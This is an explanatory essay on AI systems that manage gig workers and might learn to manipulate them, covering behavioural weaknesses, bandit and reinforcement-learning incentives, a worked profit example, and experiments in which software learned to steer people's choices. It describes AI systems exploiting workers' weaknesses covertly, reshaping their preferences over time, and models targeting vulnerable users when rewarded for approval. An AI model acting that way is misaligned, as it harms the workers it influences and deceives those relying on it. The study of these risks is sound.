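# Manipulation of human workers by AI systems that manage them

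## What the worry is, and the ideas needed to judge it

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate, pay or discipline workers. Ride-hailing and food-delivery apps made it familiar, but ordinary firms use it too. The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), a survey of employers, counts any software that fully or partly takes over tasks human managers used to do. It found that 90% of firms in the United States have at least one such tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, but this definition is broad and includes tools that don't use AI.

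A narrower worry concerns AI managers, which are systems that choose tasks, pay, messages or sanctions for human workers. An AI manager can be a platform's algorithm or an agent built on a language model. If a company rewards it for getting work done, it might learn to exploit workers' psychological weak spots, which may cost less than paying them more or convincing them.

### One request in several forms

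Suppose a courier who delivers meals as an independent contractor is about to log off at 9:45 p.m., having earned $143. There are too few couriers for the orders coming in, and the company has made completing more deliveries the goal of the system that assigns the work. She gets a message on her phone: "You're only $7 away from $150. Why stop now?"

The same request could have been made through persuasion or an incentive. Persuasion means giving a person true and relevant reasons and letting her weigh them. For example, she might be told that three orders are waiting within a kilometre, that each pays about $8, and that one ends near her home. An incentive changes the deal, say by adding $4 to every delivery after the tenth, and it is fair if the money is actually paid and she can see the terms.

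A nudge influences people's choices by changing how the options look, without removing any or making them much harder or more expensive to choose. For example, the courier's app might open on the next order, with the log-off button just below it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler introduced the term for subtle influences that help people choose better, though it is unclear whether this one helps the courier. If the company hides the log-off button three screens down, it has built a dark pattern, a design that steers people into choices they would not otherwise make and that serve the designer. Regulators mostly developed this idea to protect shoppers. *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026), a study of gig work in India, takes its definition from the country's consumer-protection authority and applies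 it to workers. Its examples include job offers with a countdown of five to ten seconds, and screens that hide the final pay until the worker has accepted.

Deception gives a courier a false belief, such as when a message tells her that pay will double at ten and it won't. A threat attaches a penalty to refusing, such as losing her pick of tomorrow's shifts if she logs off now. The threat amounts to coercion when the penalty is so heavy that nobody could reasonably expect her to refuse. The same threat may therefore coerce a courier who pays her rent from those shifts but not one who has a day job.

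The message she actually got is true, and it neither offers nor threatens anything. If it works, that is because people dislike stopping just short of a round number, and the system (or whoever wrote the message) picked $150 for that reason. A working definition of manipulation is influence that exploits a weakness or a false belief instead of giving reasons or fair incentives. Deception is then one form of manipulation, though it is useful to treat lies separately, since anyone with the facts can check them. Philosophers still dispute the boundaries of the concept. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in politics*, says that distinguishing manipulation from other forms of power, such as persuasion and coercion, is both important and difficult. *An Elusive Concept* (2025), a survey of attempts to define manipulation, raises the suspicion that no definition will succeed.

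Suppose the courier had set herself the $150 target because the rent is due. The message then reminds her of something she cares about, and it is hard to see what is wrong with it. Suppose instead that she had decided to be home by ten and the system chose the figure. A rough test is whether she would still stand by her choice after learning why the system sent her that message at that moment. The same words can pass the test for one courier and fail it for another, so it is hard to settle the matter by reading the messages alone.

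### Weaknesses that a system could use

A behavioural weakness is a regular way in which people's choices depart from what they would endorse on reflection. Eight of them matter most for paid work:

- Loss aversion: losing a sum bothers people more than gaining the same sum pleases them. A company pays a bonus on Monday and takes it back on Friday if the worker has missed her target.
- Earnings targets: a worker fixes on a figure and lets it decide when she stops. *The Labor Economics of Paid Crowdsourcing* (2010) found signs of this among people who did paid tasks online. Some of them seemed to aim for the most that a task could pay, and quit only when they saw that they would not reach it.
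- Extra effort near a goal: a rider who has made 18 of the 20 deliveries that earn a badge takes a long trip that she would have declined at noon.
- Defaults: people tend to stay with whatever happens if they do nothing. The app assigns the next order unless the courier taps to decline it.
- Sunk cost: effort already spent, which no choice can bring back, keeps people going. A driver who has waited 40 minutes at the airport waits another 40.
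- Reciprocity: people repay what looks like a gift. Gilchrist, Luca and Malhotra (2013), in *When 3 + 1 > 4*, hired 266 people and found that higher pay as such made no discernible difference to output, while an unexpected raise after they had accepted the job did lift it.
- Deference to authority: people follow an instruction because of who gives it. A warehouse picker skips her break because a suggestion on the handheld device reads like a rule.
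- Fear of a falling rating: a driver takes a job she dislikes because she thinks that one more refusal will hurt her standing.

The last entry needs a qualification. A driver is often right to worry about her rating, since drivers can lose their jobs over bad feedback from riders, as Chicago Booth Review's *How Does Work Change When Your Supervisor Is an App?* points out. The fear becomes a weakness when she overestimates the danger or the system exaggerates it.

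Managers also can't necessarily exploit every known psychological weakness. Loss aversion is one of the best known, but Iwan Barankay, an economist at the Wharton School, told Wharton Magazine that in his own experiments it "made no difference at all". In *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives*, Pierce, Rees-Jones and Blank (2025) randomly varied whether 294 car dealerships received their sales bonuses afterwards or in advance, with a clawback for missed targets. Their estimates are somewhat imprecise, but they strongly suggest that paying in advance, which should have raised sales, reduced them substantially.

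Earnings targets pose a different problem for a platform that wants more hours, because on their own they lead people to stop working. *The Impact of Behavioral and Economic Drivers on Gig Economy Workers* (Allon, Cohen and Sinchaisri, 2023) uses records from a ride-hailing company in New York, which cover drivers who turned down the chance to work as well as those who took it. Higher hourly pay made drivers more likely to work, and to work longer. But the more a driver had already earned that day or week, the less likely she was to continue, which is consistent with having an earnings target. The longer she had recently worked, the more likely she was to continue, a pattern that Allon and colleagues call inertia. Once a driver nears her own target, the platform would have to give her a new, slightly higher one to keep her working, which is roughly what the courier's message does. Allon and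 colleagues also cite earlier work on Uber drivers which suggests that any income targeting fades with experience.

### Why contractors are a special case

A company can tell an employee to stay until eleven, but it can't tell a contractor to do so while maintaining that she is a contractor. Peter Cappelli, a management professor who wrote up Barankay's remarks for Wharton Magazine, said that Uber cannot order its drivers to do anything but can entice them. Sinchaisri's *Designing and Sequencing Incentives for Gig Economy Workers* describes the same problem at a food-delivery platform in Thailand. Riders there decide whether to log on, how long to stay and which orders to accept, so the platform has to win their agreement each time.

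An AI manager can also put pressure on employees, but in a different form. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of workplace AI, found that systems in a managerial role made compliance (doing what the system steers the worker towards) the default and made deviation burdensome. A system has less need to use tricks when workers are already under pressure to comply because of their place in a hierarchy.

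A contractor who notices a trick can log off. This freedom to refuse is a real protection, but its value depends first on what she knows. *Rideshare Transparency* (2024) traced harms to drivers back to missing or unclear information about promotions, fares, routes and the allocation of rides. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Major Companies Violate Gig Workers Rights* (2025), six of seven large American platforms use opaque rules to assign jobs and set pay. The organisation also argues that the companies misclassify these workers, who should count as employees. Platforms sometimes have a decent reason to withhold information. Chicago Booth Review reports that Uber used to hide a rider's destination until the driver arrived, which kept drivers from choosing among passengers as taxi drivers notoriously had. But it also meant that drivers had to accept a job before they could judge whether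 it was worth taking.

It also matters whether a worker could go elsewhere. Barankay thought that Uber and Lyft had the whole market between them, so an unhappy driver had no real alternative. One person interviewed for *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* took the opposite view, that many gig workers use several apps and will leave a platform that pays unfairly or unclearly. Both could be right in different places. Sinchaisri notes that in Thailand, branded equipment and eligibility rules can make it harder to change platforms in the middle of a day.

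A worker with a grievance also needs somebody to take it to. Indian platforms sharply cut their local staff after the pandemic and left chatbots as the main channel for complaints, according to the interviews in *The Algorithmic-Human Manager*. Workers may also resent an AI manager less than a human one. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) had 382 people do repeated production tasks under a human manager, an AI manager or a mixture. The AI manager gave lower ratings and cut wages by 40%, yet the workers' motivation and sense of fairness did not suffer, because they reacted less emotionally to the AI's decisions. Low pay isn't manipulation, and the experiment involved no trick. But if fear of resentment helps restrain human bosses, AI managers may face less of that restraint.

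### Where the trick comes from

Three quite different histories could lie behind the courier's message.

In the first case, people design the trick and software delivers it. A product team reads some behavioural economics, writes the line about $150 and programs the app to send it whenever a courier with $140 or more tries to log off. Uber's messages to its drivers, as the press described them, look like this. The team knows what it did and probably wrote down why.

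In the second, software learns by trial which tricks work. The team supplies forty messages, and a program sends different ones to different couriers, records who stays on, and shifts towards whatever kept them riding. The program could end up sending the $150 line mainly to couriers who chase round numbers, without anyone having meant to exploit them. The only evidence would be a pattern in the program's records, which the team may never examine. Companies have long done a slower version of this by hand with A/B tests, showing two versions to two random groups and keeping the one that performs better. Alex Rosenblat, who wrote a book about Uber, told Chicago Booth Review that drivers are "the subjects of constant experiments".

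In the third, a language-model agent devises the trick while pursuing a goal. Such an agent is a program that plans steps, writes messages and operates other software to achieve what someone has asked of it. It can write a new line for this courier tonight, using what she told it last week about her daughter's school fees, instead of choosing from a menu of forty. Its training data also included a great deal of human writing about persuasion. Agents of this kind already manage people at Andon Market and elsewhere.

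Experiments with language-model managers have so far mostly measured how people feel about them. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a field experiment on Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, in which workers performed about as well, and felt about as motivated and fairly treated, under an AI manager as under a human one. It also describes five studies in which people under algorithmic management, including some who interacted live with a GPT-3-based manager, reported lower status and more negative emotions. These results don't show whether an AI manager would trick its workers.

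### Four claims that need separate evidence

The worry consists of at least four claims, and any of them could be false while the others are true. Both people who share the worry and people who dismiss it often treat it as a single claim.

Incentive is the claim that the system's objective rewards manipulation. An objective is the quantity that a system's makers train or instruct it to increase, such as completed tasks or profit. If the objective counts only completed deliveries, tricking a courier into a delivery scores as well as paying a bonus for it. If it counts profit, the trick scores higher because the platform saves the bonus. Formal theory and simulation suit this claim because the question is which strategy does best under a given objective. In simulations by Allon and colleagues, a platform that tuned its incentives to drivers' targets and inertia got 22% more capacity at no extra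 cost, or the same capacity for 30% less. The simulated platform adjusted payments rather than messages, so the results show that knowledge of workers' habits is valuable to a platform but not that a system would use tricks. Over a longer period, the objective could even discourage manipulation, if couriers who feel tricked leave.

Learnability is the claim that a system can find workers' weaknesses from data. The best evidence would come from experiments in which a system sees only what people choose and then has to steer them. Studies by economists are weaker evidence because economists know in advance what to look for. A learning system can also be misled. Sinchaisri reports a two-month experiment in which 30 regions of the Thai platform rotated through weekly bonus schemes, and the same scheme drew different responses depending on which one had run the week before. One explanation is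 that a generous week raises what riders expect to earn, so the next offer disappoints them. A system that judges each message by that night's deliveries would miss this effect of earlier weeks. Learnability matters far less when people design the tricks themselves.

Strength is the claim that the effect is large enough to matter. Testing it requires randomised experiments, preferably on real workers with real pay at stake. What counts as large depends on whether one considers the worker or the company. Working two extra minutes a night matters little to a courier, but across 100,000 couriers it adds up to more than 3,300 hours a night, which a company would notice. One useful way to judge the size of the effect is to estimate how much extra pay would have persuaded couriers to work the same two minutes.

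Finally, occurrence is the claim that all this happens in practice. Evidence for it has to come from observation: interviews, audits of apps, company records, and reports of what particular AI agents did. Interviews can show that workers see countdown timers and messages about goals, but not why a worker got a particular message or whether she would have logged off without it. Answering those questions requires records of what the system sent to everyone else and what they did next, which the company holds.

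## Theory: why a system rewarded for completed work could learn to manipulate

Each time a delivery platform offers a courier an order, its software can vary the pay and the accompanying message. If the software keeps using whichever combination earns the platform the most, it may end up manipulating the courier, even though nobody designed it to and it contains no theory of psychology.

### The learning loop

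For each offer, the software checks the worker's state, which is whatever it has on record about her at that moment, such as the time, her earnings that night and how she responded to earlier offers. It chooses a level of pay and a message, then records whether she complies. It then updates its estimate of which pay and messages get workers in that state to comply, and uses the new estimate for the next offer.

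A contextual bandit is the simplest program that learns in this way. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits. A gambler who faces several machines with unknown odds has to split her coins between testing machines and playing the one that has paid best so far. In the contextual version, the odds also depend on information available before each choice, here the worker's state. For each state *s*, the program looks for the action *a* (a combination of pay and message) with the highest expected reward, E[*r* | *s*, *a*]. If the reward is the firm's profit, it doesn't depend on why a courier accepted, so the program treats a message that informs her and one that exploits a weakness as two actions that differ only in their acceptance rates.

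Platforms already use loops like this. *The Incentives Platform at Lyft* (2022) describes software that predicts how different riders and drivers will respond to a coupon, incentive or message, then uses bandit methods to help decide who gets which. A DoorDash engineering post describes a similar way to learn which couriers to message when too few are working. It was meant to replace a system that picked recipients at random from couriers who had been active in the area. Neither source suggests that the messages exploit anyone's weaknesses, and DoorDash's program learns whom to message, not what to write.

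Learning loops can also leave workers better off. *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes a learning system that matches drivers with passengers at the ride-hailing company DiDi. In A/B tests, it raised total driver income by more than 1.3%. Better matching can help both a firm and its drivers, but problems arise when the easiest way for a system to raise its score harms workers.

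### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A completed delivery earns the firm $10 before it pays the courier. At $5 a delivery, 30% of couriers accept an offer. If the firm raises the pay to $7, 60% accept. If it instead keeps the pay at $5 and adds the line "you are $8 short of your goal", 55% accept.

| Offer | Couriers who accept | Firm's margin on each delivery | Expected margin per offer | Gain or loss to couriers per offer |
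|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 30% | $5 | $1.50 | (baseline) |
| $7 | 60% | $3 | $1.80 | +$0.90 |
| $5 with the message | 55% | $5 | $2.75 | −$0.21 |

The program picks the message because $2.75 is the largest of the three margins. The pay rise attracts slightly more couriers, but the firm also pays the extra $2 to the 30% who would have come for $5.

The program would learn this quickly. About 60 offers with the message and 60 without it are enough to detect a rise in acceptance from 30% to 55%, at 5% significance and 80% power. At those settings, a useless message would seem to make a difference one time in twenty, and the test would miss a real effect of this size one time in five. A large platform could make that many offers in minutes. But a rise of 25 percentage points is huge. Detecting a rise from 30% to 32% would take about 8,400 offers of each kind, and since that message would only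 bring the margin to $1.60, the pay rise would still be more profitable. Chance can also mislead the program. If a team tests forty useless messages at this standard, about two will seem to make a difference.

The last column of the table depends on each courier's true cost, which is the lowest pay for which she would do the delivery on reflection, counting petrol, time and tiredness. Suppose that true costs are spread evenly between $5 and $7 among the 30% of couriers who accept only because of the pay rise, and that the message sways those with the lowest costs first. The message then sways couriers with costs between $5 and about $6.67. They are paid $5 for work that costs them $5.83 on average, so they lose an average of about $0.83 each. Since they make up 25% of couriers, the loss per offer is about $0.21. The pay rise gives an extra $2 to the 30% who would have accepted anyway and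 an average gain of $1 to another 30%, which makes $0.90 per offer.

With these costs, no pay rise can earn the firm more than the message does. Even if the firm knew each reluctant courier's true cost and paid her exactly that, while still paying everyone else $5, it would earn only $2.70 per offer.

If the firm adds workers' gains and losses to the objective with some weight *w*, the pay rise scores 1.80 + 0.90*w* and the message scores 2.75 − 0.21*w*. The pay rise scores higher once *w* exceeds about 0.86, meaning that the firm values a dollar for a courier at more than about 86 cents of its own money. Even at a weight of 1, the pay rise leads only narrowly, by $2.70 to $2.54. The gap is small because two thirds of what couriers gain from the pay rise is money that the firm gives up, and the deliveries gained through the message are worth more to the firm than they cost the couriers. Adding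 up dollars therefore makes the message look almost as good as the pay rise, even though the couriers it sways are working at a loss and the firm keeps the proceeds.

### Why weaknesses are worse to know than values

A courier who accepts after reading the message might need the $8 for her rent, or she might just hate stopping short of a goal. The platform's records look the same either way. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) describes the general problem, drawing on earlier work. A person's behaviour results from her preferences and irrationalities, and the pair contains strictly more information than the behaviour does. No amount of behavioural data can therefore separate the two without assumptions about what people want.

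Gorman and Armstrong argue that an AI with its own goal is more dangerous if it knows people's irrationalities than if it knows their values. If it knows only what a courier values, it has to offer her some of that, such as an order that ends near her home, to get anything in return. An AI that knows only her weaknesses has nothing good to offer her, so it can only exploit them.

They illustrate this with a simulated system that recommends one video a day out of 1,000 and scores a point when the user watches it to the end. Each video has five features that affect how much the user enjoys it and five that work as tricks, such as cliffhangers. Each user has corresponding preferences and susceptibilities. The user finishes a video with probability e^(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²), where Δ_R is the mismatch with the user's preferences and Δ_p the mismatch with their susceptibilities. A closer match on either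 makes the user more likely to finish, but only a match in preferences makes watching worth the user's time.

A system that had complete information about its users got them to finish about 77% of the videos, compared with about 46% for a system that always picked the video they would like best. On a scale where 0 is what users would have got from doing something else, the first system left them at about −2.4 and the second at about +3. Systems that started with partial information also left users below 0. One given only users' preferences did the least harm at first, then did more as it learned which tricks worked. Another, given only their irrationalities, started by exploiting those as much as it could and became less harmful as it learned what users liked.

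Gorman and Armstrong built the harm into the model by giving tricks no value to the user, so the harm itself is not a finding. The more useful result is that all the systems that maximised completed videos were approaching the same −2.4. What a system knew on the first day affected only the early damage, while its objective determined the long-run outcome. For a labour platform, this suggests that if the system can learn workers' weaknesses from their responses, withholding data about those weaknesses would only delay the harm.

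A system that starts out knowing little about a user might not stay at a disadvantage for long. In another version of the simulation, the system received one fact about the user's preferences or irrationalities each time she rejected a video, and it soon did almost as well as the system that knew everything. A language-model manager may learn about a courier in a similar way when she writes to explain why she turned down an order.

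### What changes over longer periods

A contextual bandit evaluates each offer by its immediate result. Reinforcement learning is the wider family of methods in which an action can also change the state the program faces next. The program tries to maximise its total reward over a sequence of steps, whose length is called the horizon. With a longer horizon, the program can get more reward by changing the worker as well as getting her to accept the next offer.

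Suppose a courier doesn't usually work on Fridays, but would do so out of habit after working three Fridays for a $20 bonus each time. Each Friday she works brings the firm $6 before any bonus, so the firm loses $14 on each of the three bonus Fridays and makes up the $42 over the next seven. A program that judges each Friday separately will never pay the bonus, but one that judges by the year's total profit will. If a generous week makes the next offer disappointing, as it may have done in Sinchaisri's Thai experiment, a program with a long enough horizon might also learn to lower workers' expectations by keeping offers low for a month, so that $5.50 feels generous.

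Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a formal model of systems that can change the people they deal with. In ordinary reinforcement learning models, one fixed function *R* scores every outcome. In theirs, the score is *R*_θ, where θ stands for the person's current preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the system's actions can change θ. In one example, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob scores the first step at −100, but once he has changed, he scores each further step at +100. If the system maximises the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step, changing him is worthwhile at any horizon longer than two steps.

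That system is trying to please Bob, while an AI manager that maximises completed deliveries doesn't need to please the courier, so the comparison is imperfect. But Carroll and colleagues' findings about horizons still apply, because they depend only on when influence increases reward. A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible, since some take many steps. It also gives the system time to make up for any reward it loses while influencing someone. They prove that, in a simple class of cases where a person can switch permanently to a new state of mind, influence is always optimal over a long enough horizon if the average reward after the switch is higher than the best available without it.

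Optimizing over a short horizon isn't safe either. A false claim that an area is about to get busy may bring a courier out tonight but make her ignore every alert next month, and a program that optimizes only for tonight won't account for that loss. Clickbait creates the same problem, and avoiding it was one reason YouTube looked into longer horizons.

A firm also cannot be sure that its system has a short horizon. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, show that short-sighted training can hide an incentive from a program, while an outer process that chooses between versions of the program brings it back. On a platform, the outer process could be a team that retrains the system each month and keeps whichever version had the best quarter. Each version optimizes only for that night's results, but the team selects for whatever worked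 over three months, including changes in couriers' habits.

### Control incentives

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to look for the problem in the worked example before anyone has data. The method uses a causal influence diagram, which marks the system's decision and the quantity it is meant to maximise (its utility), with arrows showing what affects what. In the courier's case, one chain of arrows runs from the message to how she feels about stopping, then to whether she accepts, and then to profit. Another runs directly from the pay to her acceptance.

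They say that a system has an instrumental control incentive over a variable *X* if its effect on *X* is a means to a higher score. The incentive exists if the system could change its expected score by choosing how its decision affects *X* separately from everything else the decision affects. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through *X* to the utility. The courier's feelings about stopping lie on such a path, so the incentive is possible.

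The test takes little effort and can be done on paper, but it doesn't separate manipulation from honest persuasion. An honest message about three nearby orders also works by influencing the courier's thinking, so it lies on the same sort of path as a trick. The diagram shows only that an incentive could exist, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that it can't compare the strength of different incentives. In the worked example, what matters is the difference between $1.80 and $2.75, which no arrow shows.

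A system may also have an incentive and not act on it. Krueger and colleagues distinguish an incentive that is present, because the behaviour would raise the score, from one that the program acts on. The program might have too little data, or another incentive might outweigh this one. The theory therefore supports the claim about incentive from the previous section much better than the claim about learnability.

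### When learned influence counts as manipulation

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, discuss how to recognise manipulation that no designer intended. They find that definitions of manipulation draw on incentive, intent, covertness and harm, each of which is hard to measure.

An incentive exists if influencing people raises the system's reward in training. The $8 message meets this condition, but so would an honest one. Intent is meant to exclude accidents. A bandit that is still exploring sends some messages at random, so sending a trick once is weaker evidence of intent than sending it every evening. Carroll and colleagues count a system as having intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, whether or not it has a mind. One practical test is to change the situation and see whether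 the system adapts. If the $8 message stopped working and the program switched to another line that kept couriers riding, this would suggest that it had sent the first message for its effect.

Covertness is the degree to which people don't know how a system is trying to change them. The courier can read the message, but she can't see that the program chose it because people like her tend to give in to it. Asking her whether she noticed would be unreliable, since the question might plant the idea. Covertness is also an imperfect sign of manipulation. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) points to guilt trips, which can be quite open and still manipulate people. For example, an app might tell the courier how disappointed a hungry family would be if she logged off.

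Harm is harder to measure than it looks in the worked example, which puts it at 83 cents for each courier who is swayed. That figure assumes that someone knows the courier's true cost. In practice, one would have to estimate what she would have done, and what she would have come to want, if the system hadn't existed or had behaved differently. The estimate may depend on whether the system is compared with a random message, a human dispatcher or a rival app. Some influences that bypass people's reasoning also seem to benefit them.

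Carroll and colleagues don't reduce all this to one definition. Intent and covertness are probably the most useful starting points for a firm checking its own system, because the firm has the records. It can see whether the program sends the message more often to couriers who respond to round numbers, and ask itself whether it would be willing to tell those couriers so.

### Reasons to doubt the argument

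A firm might find that paying more is cheaper than manipulating people. In the worked example, the raise earns the firm more than the message if the message lifts acceptance to less than 36%, and real messages may well be that weak. The raise can also earn more if few people would accept at the lower pay, because little of it then goes to people who would have accepted anyway. If only 5% accepted at $5, a message that again added 25 points would earn $1.50 per offer, while a raise that still brought acceptance to 60% would earn $1.80. Platforms do put a lot of work into pay. *Managing Supply and Demand Balance Through Machine Learning* (Sajin, 2021) says that DoorDash generally raises couriers' pay when demand is high, and describes a system that allocates the incentives in advance. So the objection holds where messages are weak or the firm can aim its raises at the hours and areas with too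 few couriers. But a firm can also combine raises with messages, which cost almost nothing to send.

Workers might also see through the message, but in the example it would have to lose about three quarters of its effect before the pay rise became the better choice. That could happen if couriers see the same line every night. It is less likely if new couriers keep arriving or a language model writes a new line each time.

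A related objection is that workers who feel exploited will leave. If the firm can't replace them, the message stops being worthwhile once it shortens the average courier's stay by about 35%. If the firm can replace them, losing them matters much less. Suppose that recruiting a courier costs $200 and that she would stay for 1,000 offers under the pay rise. The firm would do better by paying her more only if the message made her leave within about 170 offers. Even then, the risk of departures can deter the system only if its objective includes them, which it won't if the program counts only tonight's deliveries.

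Workers also need some idea of what they are losing before they will leave over it. *Fair Incentives for Repeated Engagement* (2021) notes that many economic models of platforms assume that workers know their expected earnings and decide on that basis whether to work. The courier's loss of 83 cents is hard to notice. If the message sways her twice a night on 250 nights a year, she loses about $417, but she never sees that total. Low pay is easier to see. *Daily Turking* (2021), a study of longer projects on Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, cites research that found poor pay was the strongest reason workers abandoned a task. Even so, a bad experience doesn't always keep workers from returning. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), a thesis on crowd work, cites a finding that pay affects whether workers drop out of a task but not whether they return for the second wave of a study.

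Reputation could make up for what individual workers fail to notice. *Daily Turking* mentions outside sites where workers warn each other about bad clients and recommend good ones. This works better for complaints that many people share, such as unpaid work, than when every courier gets a different message, because nobody can tell from her own screen that the system tailors its messages to each person.

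Competition for workers discourages manipulation if workers are scarce, know enough to compare platforms, and can switch easily. But competition for customers may encourage it where workers are plentiful and customers care mostly about price. In the example, a firm that uses the message earns $0.95 more per offer than one that uses the pay rise, and it can spend some of that on lower delivery fees. An honest rival then loses customers unless it copies the message.

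Developers train language models to be honest, but this would not necessarily stop an AI manager built on one from manipulating workers, because many manipulative messages are true. Such a model might refuse to tell a courier that pay will double at ten when it won't, but still send "You are $8 short of your goal" when that is true. The 2023 paper by Carroll and colleagues gives the example of someone who wants to keep you off a plane and tells you about real recent crashes. Even if a model wrote only honest messages and had no goal of influencing anyone, a separate program could test forty of them and keep the ones that exploit a weakness.

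Further training can also undo good behaviour. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) found in simulations that models rewarded for users' approval learned to single out vulnerable users, even when only 2% of users were vulnerable. Honesty training is therefore a good defence against false promises as long as nobody later trains the model on compliance, but it does little against true messages that a system selects for their effect.

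### Changing the objective

If the objective creates the incentive to manipulate, one remedy is to add a term for workers' welfare, as in the worked example. The term's weight has to be high, and how high depends on what the term counts. If it counts workers' losses but not their gains, the weight needed for the pay rise to score highest increases from 0.86 to about 4.6.

A harder problem is that the system cannot directly measure how much the work burdens a courier. It relies on a proxy, such as the rating she gives her night's work, and it can influence that proxy. The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues compares eight ways to decide which of a person's changing judgements a system should serve, and finds weaknesses in all of them. If the firm counts the rating that a courier gives each night, the system can earn more reward by lowering her expectations. If the firm asks her at the end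 of the year, the system is rewarded for anything that has made her content by then. If the firm relies on what she said when she joined, the system may keep giving her late shifts that she no longer wants. Carroll and colleagues also propose allowing only what every possible version of her would prefer to having no system. In some of their examples, the only policy that meets this standard is to do nothing, which a delivery company could not use.

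A simpler remedy is to let the system tell couriers only the pay, the distance and the number of waiting orders. This rules out the $8 line and is easy to audit. But the system can still learn when to send a permitted message and to whom. It might tell a courier about a waiting order when she is most tired and least able to weigh it. If it also sets pay, it can use pay to steer people. *Power of Bonus in Pricing for Crowdsourcing* (2018) reports an experiment in which 480 online workers looked for typing errors under eight pay schemes, with 60 people in each. A $0.40 bonus that workers got only if they passed a 90% threshold was about as useful to the employer as a $1.40 bonus that grew with the amount of work done, though the larger bonus cost 5.7 times as much. The suggested explanation is that people who had started didn't want to give up and risk getting nothing. Threshold bonuses aren't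 wrong in themselves, and groups of 60 are small, but the result suggests that a system that sends no messages could still exploit people's reluctance to stop before reaching a threshold.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) suggests leaving the system free to act but giving it no credit for certain effects. The designers mark part of the world as delicate, meaning that its right state is hard to specify and deliberate manipulation can easily damage it. They then score each action as though the delicate part had stayed as it would have been under some default action. In the worked example, the delicate part could be the courier's feelings about an unfinished goal, and the default could be to send no message. The system would then score the message using the 30% acceptance rate it gets when it sends none. At that rate the message would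 earn $1.50, so the system would choose the pay rise.

This elegant solution removes the incentive to change the delicate state but leaves the system free to take advantage of it, which matters a great deal for workers. Farquhar and colleagues describe an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is standing on the short path, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and collects a reward of 10. An agent with a path-specific objective takes the long way round for a reward of 1, but if the person ends up in the river for some other reason, it takes the short path. A courier's weaknesses are mostly there already. If she is tired and close to a target she set herself, the system can still offer her $5 instead of $7 because it expects her to accept.

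Removing the incentive doesn't always prevent the change, either. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in a simulation where users become more interested in whatever a recommender shows them. The method reduced the drift in users' preferences compared with ordinary training, with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but didn't eliminate it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. A dispatch system with no incentive to build habits could still build them by sending a courier orders at the same hour every night.

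The method also requires a correct causal diagram, a way to observe or estimate workers' mental states, and a simulation good enough to calculate what would have happened under the default. Someone has to decide what counts as delicate. If a firm marks only the courier's feelings about her goal as delicate, the system can exploit her fear of a bad rating instead. If the firm marks all her beliefs, the system gets no credit for truthfully telling her that three orders are waiting around the corner, so it has no incentive to mention them.

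## Experiments in which a system learned to steer people

An objective can reward exploiting people's weaknesses even if the system never finds any. Experiments are needed to show whether software can find them from data, and the clearest test so far used very simple tasks. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) gave a program records of how people had behaved, a goal, and a limit on what it could do, but no theory of psychology or list of known biases. They then tested it on new people.

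### How the program practised

Dezfouli and colleagues call the program an adversary. It needed hundreds of thousands of practice steps, far too many to run on people, so they first built a model of human behavior for it to practice on.

They started with the choices that people made in a task under ordinary conditions. To these they fitted a small recurrent neural network, a kind of network that carries a summary of the past forward from one choice to the next. After each choice, the network takes in what the person did, what reward she got and what is now on her screen. It then updates its summary and gives a probability to each thing she might do next. Fitting the network means adjusting its parameters Θ to make this loss as small as possible:

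*L*(Θ) = −Σ log π(*a*)

The sum runs over every choice *a* that every person made, and π(*a*) is the probability the network gave to that choice beforehand. A choice given a probability of 80% adds about 0.22 to the loss, and one given 10% adds about 2.3, so a lower loss means the network predicted people's choices better.

Next, they froze the network and trained the adversary against it with reinforcement learning. At each step, the adversary chose what the simulated person would see or receive, and its reward depended on how well the person's responses matched its goal. In two of the three tasks, the adversary also had access to the network's summary of the person's past choices.

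Real people then replaced the simulated person. In those two tasks, the network now only tracked each person's choices and passed its summary to the adversary.

A labour platform could copy much of this procedure, since it already has records of workers' ordinary behaviour. It could also perfect its strategy before using it on couriers, who would then have no clumsy early versions to learn from.

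The stand-in network is trained only on records of people in ordinary conditions. An adversary may push people into situations that those records don't cover, where the network predicts badly. Dezfouli and colleagues used very small networks to limit this problem. The adversaries still did somewhat worse with real people than in simulation in both tasks where the paper compares the two.

### Choices, slips and trust

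In the first task, people repeatedly chose between two squares on a screen. A smiley face meant that the chosen square carried a reward, worth one cent, and a sad face meant that it didn't. Before each turn, the adversary decided which squares would carry a reward. Its goal was to get people to choose one square, the target, as often as possible, but it had to give each square exactly 25 rewards and couldn't misreport them.

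Dezfouli and colleagues fitted the stand-in to 484 people from an earlier study, then tested the adversary on 157 people from Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. These people chose the target square 70% of the time, although the other square had just as many rewards.

People saw only the result of the square they picked, and the adversary exploited this. In simulations, it began by rewarding the target several times in a row. Once the simulated person had settled on the target, it put the other square's rewards on turns when she was unlikely to choose that square, so she never found out about them. It then rewarded the target just often enough to keep her there, and more often for a while if she strayed. Some simulated people tried the other square, got nothing and went straight back to the target, so the adversary learned to reward the other square on the turn right after such a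 try, when they would miss it.

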